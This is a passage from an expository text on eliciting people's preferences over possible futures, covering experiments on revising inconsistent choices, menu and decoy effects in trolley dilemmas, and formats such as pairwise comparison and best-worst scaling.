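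Another remedy is to present arguments for both sides. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against a principle closely related to independence, and many continued to violate it. Their study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but Humphrey and Kruse obtained similar results in larger experiments half a century later. Nobody seems to have tested transitivity this way on the same scale.

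Benjamin and colleagues tested for pressure in another way. In roughly half of the pairs of answers they asked students to reconsider, the two answers already agreed. Students changed those only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent when the answers conflicted, so an invitation to revise was not enough to make people change their minds. But the screens for the two cases did not put equal pressure on the students. When answers conflicted, students read that they had chosen one plan in one question, "but" the other plan in another. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that "but" hints at an error and recommend "and" instead. Herweg and colleagues used more neutral wording, but they changed so much else that we can't tell how much difference the wording made.

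One result counts against the idea that the students simply made all their answers match. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. This happened in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end, even though the computer pointed out these conflicts like any others. The students apparently thought the earlier decision mattered and were willing to stand by their answers.

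They may have felt less strongly about cycles. Before the students made any choices, Benjamin and colleagues described a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half of the returning students said they could imagine feeling this way. Many of them later removed cycles from their own answers, but they may just have been willing to produce a ranking when a computer asked for one, without having come to see cycles as irrational.

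### Consistent answers and accurate ones

Even if respondents felt no pressure, their revised answers could be more consistent without being closer to what they value. A respondent with a cycle among A, B and C can remove it by reversing any one of her answers, but each reversal puts a different future first, and at most one of the resulting rankings can match her values. She might choose the right one because the conflict made her think harder about the futures, or she might choose arbitrarily, for example by reversing the answer at the top of the screen.

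The studies can show that revision makes answers more consistent, at least for the rest of the session. It is much harder to establish that revision makes them more accurate, because the researchers have no independent record of what people value. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed revised choices were closer to people's real preferences and did not validate this. They also estimate that random error in the students' answers fell by about 70 per cent, but they assume that every student has underlying preferences that satisfy the axioms. The estimate therefore can't show whether someone with a genuine cycle has moved closer to her own values or away from them.

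Benjamin and colleagues' best evidence for accuracy comes from comparing the two sessions. If revision brings people closer to a stable set of preferences, their revised answers should agree across sessions more often than their first answers do. Agreement rose from 68.1 to 72.2 per cent. This improvement is small and has another possible explanation. A student who settled every conflict with the same habit, such as taking the riskier plan, would also give more consistent answers across sessions. The researchers looked for several simple habits in the students' choices and found little sign of them, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

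The reasons people gave are also ambiguous. When students revised conflicting answers, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38 per cent of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. If we take the second reason literally, the procedure helped to create the preference it recorded. A planner who wants to help people reach a considered view of the town's future may welcome this, but it is a problem if the planner wants to measure the view they already hold.

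Revision may not always reflect better thinking. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants took a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped it in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 and 30 per cent). If careful thought led people to the axiom, we would expect the more reflective group to favour it more. This is only a correlation for one axiom, but it is a reason not to assume that revised answers are wiser.

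Benjamin and colleagues suggest checking whether people's later choices in real life match their revised answers. That is possible with pensions, but hardly anyone gets to choose between whole futures. They also suggest keeping the respondent's original answers and later offering her the chance to change a revised answer back, which would work for world states. If she often changes answers back, the planner has little reason to trust the revisions more than the originals.

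## Showing more than two alternatives at once

The planner can try to prevent contradictions, rather than point them out after the interview, by showing the respondent more of the options before she answers. Someone who sees futures A, B, C and D together may notice things she would miss in any single pair. But the extra options may also sway her for reasons unrelated to the futures she is comparing.

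### Features that are hard to judge alone

One argument for larger menus is that people can misjudge an option when they see it alone. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people to price a 10,000-word dictionary in very good condition, a 20,000-word dictionary in fair condition, or both. People who saw only one dictionary priced the smaller one higher, but people who saw both priced the larger one higher.

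Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 words is a lot for a dictionary, but anyone can tell whether a book is in good condition. The easy feature therefore dominates when people judge options one at a time (separate evaluation). The difficult feature gains weight when people see the options side by side (joint evaluation). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues argue that practically every judgement uses one of these modes or a combination of both.

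Showing alternatives together (joint evaluation) can correct an obvious error. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24 pieces. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

Sometimes it is less clear whether the joint or the separate judgement is the error. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of two job offers. One job paid $75,000 to the applicant and to everyone with similar credentials. The other paid the applicant $85,000 and similar people $95,000. People rated the equal offer more favourably when they saw the offers separately, but chose the $85,000 job when they saw both. Someone who takes the $85,000 job will work every day with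 colleagues who earn more than she does, and won't have the other offer there to remind her that it paid $10,000 less. Her separate judgement may be a better guide to how she will feel. The same may be true when people compare possible futures for a town, since its residents will live in only one of them.

Pairwise comparison is already a form of joint evaluation, so it avoids the worst of the dictionary problem. But a pair shows only which option is better on a feature, not how much the difference matters. Suppose the planner adds air pollution to the descriptions, with a reading of 9 for future A and 14 for future C. The respondent can see that A is cleaner, but she may not know whether five units matter. The gap will look trivial if a third future has a reading of 60, and as large as possible if every other future falls between 9 and 14. A third option gives her a sense of scale, but that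 scale depends on which option the planner adds. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that adding a third option changed the usual reversals between separate and joint evaluation.

### Unger's trolleys

Most people think it right to switch a runaway trolley that is about to kill several people onto a side track where it will kill one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*, the philosopher Peter Unger claimed that the second judgement was misguided and that people would abandon it if they saw more options. In one of his cases, an empty trolley is heading for six people.

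| Option | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 |
| Switch the trolley to a track where three people are trapped | 3 |
| Send a light trolley with two passengers into it | 2 |
| Send a heavy man on roller skates into its path by remote control | 1 |

Unger predicted that people who saw only the first and last options would prefer to do nothing, and that people who saw all four would prefer to sacrifice the skater. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer called Unger's explanations of such shifts "devastating" for the practice of testing moral theories against intuitions.

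These choices are between acts, so the results don't carry over directly to world states. Someone can think a world with one death is better than a world with six and still refuse to kill that one person. But if extra options can change a judgement as firm as the one against pushing someone, they can probably change a judgement about income and forests.

Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, tested the prediction with Unger's own wording. It failed for the people who saw only two options, because 70 of the 84 (83 per cent) already chose to sacrifice the skater. Among those who saw four options, 60 chose to sacrifice the skater and six chose to do nothing. The skater's share of these 66 answers was 91 per cent, but the rise could be due to chance. Wiegmann and Meyer suspected that Unger's wording drew so much attention to the number of deaths that support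 for sacrificing the skater had little room to grow.

They therefore wrote a new story, in which a train is about to kill nine railway workers. On the short menu, an employee called Carl could push a heavy worker off a bridge or do nothing. The long menu added four ways to save the nine by killing two, three, four or five others, with a trapdoor or by redirecting trains. Each participant saw only one of the menus.

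| Menu | Push one worker | Another intervention | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 46 | not offered | 36 |
| Six options | 45 | 26 | 15 |

Among the people who chose either to push or to do nothing, 56 per cent chose to push when shown the short menu and 75 per cent when shown the long one. The difference was statistically significant, and Wiegmann and Meyer took it as support for Unger.

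### Who changed their minds?

The raw counts suggest a different interpretation. Pushing gained no support, since 46 of 82 people chose it from the short menu and 45 of 86 from the long one. Doing nothing lost more than half of its support, and the four new options together gained about as much as it lost.

This is a problem for the models that turn choices into utilities. On a menu of any length, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

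share of x = exp(ux) / (sum of exp(u) over every option on the menu).

If we divide the share of x by the share of y, the sum cancels and leaves exp(ux − uy), which depends only on x and y. Extra options can reduce both shares, but the ratio has to stay constant. This is the statistical version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the experiment, the ratio of pushing to inaction rose from 46:36, or about 1.3, to 45:15, or 3. Fitting the model to each menu separately would put pushing above inaction on the utility scale by 0.25 for the first menu and 1.10 for the second.

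But the ratio can change even if nobody changes their mind. Wiegmann and Meyer asked a third group whether Carl should throw a switch that would kill five workers to save the nine, and 86 per cent said that he should. Suppose everyone who would push would also throw a switch. Then 56 per cent of people would do either, 30 per cent would throw a switch but not push, and 14 per cent would do neither. If the 30 per cent chose one of the new interventions when they could, the 86 people with the long menu should have answered like this:

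| | Push one worker | Another intervention | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted if nobody changes their mind | 48 | 26 | 12 |
| Actual | 45 | 26 | 15 |

The match is very close. The extra options may have given another choice to people who objected to pushing. That explanation doesn't fully fit, because eight of the 26 chose the trapdoor, which drops two workers in front of the train and seems at least as objectionable as pushing one. Still, the rise from 56 to 75 per cent is only weak evidence that showing more options makes anyone more willing to push.

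The third experiment provides much better evidence. Each participant now saw both menus, in one of two orders, and the short version asked only whether Carl should push the worker. When this question came first, 25 of 85 people (29 per cent) said yes. When it came after the six-option menu, 62 of 84 (74 per cent) did. The question and the available acts were the same in both cases, so seeing the six-option menu first must have changed people's answers.

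Answering the short question first also influenced choices from the long menu, but this effect was weaker. Among people who chose either pushing or inaction from the long menu, 83 per cent chose pushing if they saw that menu first, compared with 56 per cent if they had already answered the short question. Even so, at least 15 of the 60 people who rejected pushing in the short question went on to choose it from the long menu.

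Someone who has just picked pushing as the best of six options may approve of it a minute later merely to be consistent, so these results don't show that people had come to understand it better. The form of the question matters too. In the second experiment, 56 per cent of people chose pushing when they had to pick one of two options, nearly twice the share who approved of it in the third experiment when the yes-or-no question came first.

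Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, gave the same kind of problem to lay people and experts in moral philosophy, and found the experts no less susceptible to the influence of extra options. Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that 32 per cent of the philosophers accepted pushing when they saw the two-option case first, and 55 per cent did when they saw it after the six-option case.

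### Two dilemmas side by side

Barak-Corren and colleagues took a different approach and combined two separate dilemmas into one. They divided 300 people into three groups.

1. The first group could divert a runaway boxcar from three workers onto a track where it would kill one.
2. The second group could open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of a boxcar, killing him but saving five workers.
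3. The third group stood between two railway lines where both emergencies were happening at once, and had time to use only one switch.

| | Divert | Drop | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert case alone | 75.5% | not offered | 24.5% |
| Drop case alone | not offered | 41% | 59% |
| Both together | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

Judged separately, diverting was far more popular than dropping. Judged together, it was the least popular choice of all.

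Much of this fall needs no special explanation, because the combined case offers a way to save more lives. Diverting the first boxcar now leaves five people to die on the other line, whereas dropping the man leaves only three, so a person who finds both acts acceptable has a good reason to drop him. If everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar, and nobody's views changed, we would expect 41 per cent to drop, 34.5 per cent to divert and 24.5 per cent to do nothing. About 41 points of the fall from 75.5 to 18.1 per cent could therefore come from people who chose to save more lives, which leaves about 16 points to explain.

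Most of those 16 points went to doing nothing. This is odd, because doing nothing now leads to eight deaths instead of three. It also conflicts with every random utility model, not just Bradley-Terry. These models assume that each person picks whatever seems best at that moment, so a new option can take choices away from the old ones but can't add to them. The increase in inaction was borderline statistically significant in this experiment. In a second experiment, which asked some people what they would do and others what they should do, the increase was clear when the two groups were combined.

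Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that when people have to compare two cases, they look for a principle and settle on one they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but the principle that fits people's answers to the separate cases is harder to state. It permits harm as a side effect, as when the diverted boxcar hits someone, but forbids using a person's death as the means of saving others. In earlier research, most people could not explain why they judged such cases differently, and few mentioned this principle. Alternatively, people may have found the choice so unpleasant that they avoided making it.

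The researchers tested this further by asking people in the combined case what they would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert. A person who does nothing because she thinks it wrong to use people might have been expected to divert. In a third experiment, people rated how moral each act was. When each act was rated alone on a scale from 1 to 10, diverting averaged 6.0 and dropping 5.0. People who compared the two directly leaned towards dropping, but by only 0.45 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

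### Information or distraction

These results could mean that larger menus reveal what matters to people or that they obscure it. The first reading is clearly right about the dinnerware, and it fits normal practice in philosophy. Kauppinen argues that philosophers judge cases well only when they can consider them alongside similar ones and know what question the cases are meant to settle. On this view, an isolated pair is an unnatural test, and the planner should want the respondent to think about several futures at once.

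Supporters of the first reading can also cite the greater stability of answers to the six-option menu. Most people who saw the menu first still chose pushing when they reached the short question, while many who started with the short question later changed their minds. But a stable answer can be wrong, and people may stick to a principle because it is simple.

Wiegmann and Meyer offer three possible explanations for their results, and only one of them is flattering to the long menu:

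- Comparing six options takes effort, which may make people think more carefully.
- The options differ in many ways, but the number of deaths is the easiest difference to compare, so people may concentrate on it and neglect the rest.
- Five of the six options involve intervening, so people may assume that one of the five is right and then find it hard to justify any but the one with the fewest deaths.

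Under the last two, the answer would depend on which options the experimenter included. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shallow and others that supports this possibility. It gave people three options: push one person, redirect the trolley, or do nothing and let five die. When redirecting the trolley would kill two people, approval of pushing fell. When it would kill four, approval of doing nothing fell. In each case, the option that lost approval was the one with a death toll closer to that of redirecting. That reversal would be hard to explain if a third option only helped people see what matters. The same pattern doesn't seem to explain the six-option menu, where most of the extra options had death tolls closer to that of pushing but took their support from doing nothing.

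Careful thought doesn't seem to reliably protect judgements from the way options are presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order of two scenarios influenced philosophers at least as much as other people. They urged some of the philosophers to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. According to Kauppinen, about 23 per cent of this group rated switching the trolley as bad as pushing the man when the switch case came first, compared with 39 per cent when pushing came first. Kauppinen's explanation is that several considerations conflict, and making one of them more noticeable can change a weak judgement. Adding more options could easily change judgements in the same way.

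A third possibility is that an extra option gives people a good reason to change their preference. Budd notes in *On Conditional Reasons* that, in well-known cases from ethics and decision theory, adding an option that someone would never choose can rationally reverse her preference between two others. Temkin's three towns may be an example. Mixed, with its better-off and worse-off groups, may seem acceptable compared with Small, but once Equal is available, a council that chooses Mixed is also refusing to share the town's wealth more fairly. For someone who cares about that refusal, Equal is relevant to the choice between Mixed and Small.

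Experiments alone therefore can't tell the planner which menu to trust. Wiegmann and Meyer observe that a utilitarian can say the long menu frees people from a limited view of the problem, while an opponent can say it corrupts their judgement. Each will choose the menu that supports the theory it was supposed to test. When there is a real decision to make, it is sensible to show the options that are actually available. If the council can only choose between A and C, the respondent's preference between them on a menu with ten imaginary futures matters little. But a planner who wants to know how someone ranks world states in general has no real set of options to copy.

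### Decoys and overload

The planner can influence the result even with an extra option that nobody wants. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested decoys on 51 students who had to choose between rescue plans after a hurricane. In one example, the two serious plans were:

- **Plan 1:** a 40 per cent chance of saving 25 people.
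- **Plan 2:** a 30 per cent chance of saving 33 people.

The plans would save 10 and 9.9 people on average, so neither has much of an advantage. One version of the question added a 40 per cent chance of saving 22 people, which is plainly worse than Plan 1. The other added a 25 per cent chance of saving 33, which is plainly worse than Plan 2. Each student answered both versions of ten such problems, mixed together in random order.

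Students usually chose the same plan both times. In roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases, they switched plans, each time choosing the one the decoy made look good. Some switched in the opposite direction, as we would expect if they found the choice close. But with decoys like the ones above, 84 per cent of switches between the two serious plans followed the decoy, compared with 33 per cent for control options that were worse than both plans. Hao and Lewis also found reversals in questions with fewer numbers, such as which prisoner to release, although the size of the effect varied.

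A planner who preferred future A to future C could use this by adding a copy of A with an average income of $48,000 instead of $50,000 to the menu. To help C, the planner could add a copy of C with 35 km² of forest instead of 40. Both menus would look fair, and the planner might even create one by accident, since a list of possible futures often contains several versions of the same plan.

The decoy effect is fairly small, and following a decoy may be partly reasonable. Someone who can't work out the exact value of two options can at least see that one of them beats the decoy, which could be weak evidence in its favour. When Hao and Lewis gave a separate group of students gambles for money with the same numbers as the rescue plans, following the decoys was associated with choosing gambles with higher average winnings. They found no such association for the rescue plans. Horvath and Wiegmann,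 in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people for five possible biases, including the decoy effect. In both groups, the decoy had a significant effect only by a lenient statistical standard.

Large menus also demand a lot of attention. Four futures with three features each present the respondent with 12 numbers, and ten futures with six features present 60. *How do we decide between (too) many options?* discusses a "distractor effect", in which a poor third option interferes with the choice between two better ones, and attributes it to limited attention. People would do best to ignore the poor option, but they have to look at it to find out that it is poor. A respondent who can't take in 60 numbers will probably use a shortcut, such as comparing only incomes. Limited attention may also explain the rise in inaction in the combined trolley case. If a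 long menu includes "keep the town as it is", an overwhelmed respondent may choose it to avoid the effort of deciding, and the planner will record a preference for the status quo.

### Practical formats

A compromise is to show a few options at a time and ask for more than one answer. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere devised in 1987, the respondent sees a small menu and picks the best and the worst option on it. Suppose she sees the town's four futures and says that B is best and D is worst. These two answers settle five of the six pairs:

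- B is better than A, C and D.
- A and C are better than D.

Only A and C remain undecided. Finding the best and the worst of four options with separate pairs would take four questions.

Asking for the best and worst options settles a smaller share of the pairs as the menu grows. With n options, the two answers settle 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 7 of 10 for five options but only 17 of 45 for ten. The method also does not make a very long list manageable. There are 12 ways to pick a best and a worst from four options, so each question can divide the remaining rankings by at most 12, compared with 2 for a pair. Ranking 1,000 futures would take at least 2,380 such questions instead of 8,530 pairwise ones. If a menu of four takes more than about 3.6 times as long to answer as a pair, the respondent saves no time.

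The five pairs are also inferences. The planner assumes that someone who picks B from a menu of four would also pick it if A were the only alternative, and decoys and trolley cases give reason to doubt this. The planner can reduce the risk by showing every option equally often and pairing it equally often with every other. For example, 13 futures can be arranged in 13 menus of four so that every two futures meet exactly once. The respondent gives 26 answers, which settle 65 of the 78 pairs. Each future appears on four menus with different alternatives each time, so no single decoy can help it every time. If a future wins easily on one menu and comes last on another, the planner should check whether it faced stronger competition on the second or whether the other options made it look better or worse than it is.

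A planner can instead ask the respondent to rank everything on the menu. A full ranking orders every pair, but like merge sort it hides any cycle in her preferences. Like a forced choice, it also makes her put one future above another even if she can't compare them. Full rankings are probably most useful for short lists of familiar things.

| Format | Work for four futures | Pairs settled | Can it reveal a cycle? |
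|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 questions | 6, all asked directly | Yes |
| Merge sort | 4 or 5 questions | 6, some inferred | No |
| Best-worst | 2 answers to one menu | 5, all inferred | Only by comparing several menus |
| Full ranking | 1 list | 6, all inferred | No |

For world states, it seems best to start with pairs and then let the respondent review the whole list. The planner asks about pairs in random order, including some that merge sort would skip, then shows her the ranking that her answers imply and invites her to move anything that looks out of place. This lets her correct slips, such as the misread question that dropped her favourite future to third place. Because she sees the full ranking only after comparing the pairs, it can't have influenced those answers, although earlier pairs may have influenced later ones.

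The planner should keep both versions. If she moves a future up the list, she may have noticed something she had overlooked, or the other futures now shown with it may have acted as decoys. To find out, the planner can show her the same two futures again on a few small menus, each with different alternatives. If she prefers A to C on every menu, the planner can be fairly confident about that pair. If her answer changes from menu to menu, the planner can ask what the other futures made her think of. When she gives a reason she would stand by, such as a fairer way to share the town's wealth, the planner should add that feature to the descriptions and ask about the pair again.

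A long list is also hard to review. Nobody can check 1,000 futures at a glance, and if the planner shows the respondent only the top ten, she will never see an excellent future that fell to 900th place because of one careless click. The planner could show her ten futures from evenly spaced positions in the ranking, then repeat this with other sets of ten. Futures so far apart should be easy to put in order, so a serious mistake would stand out, but showing her every future once would take 100 lists.
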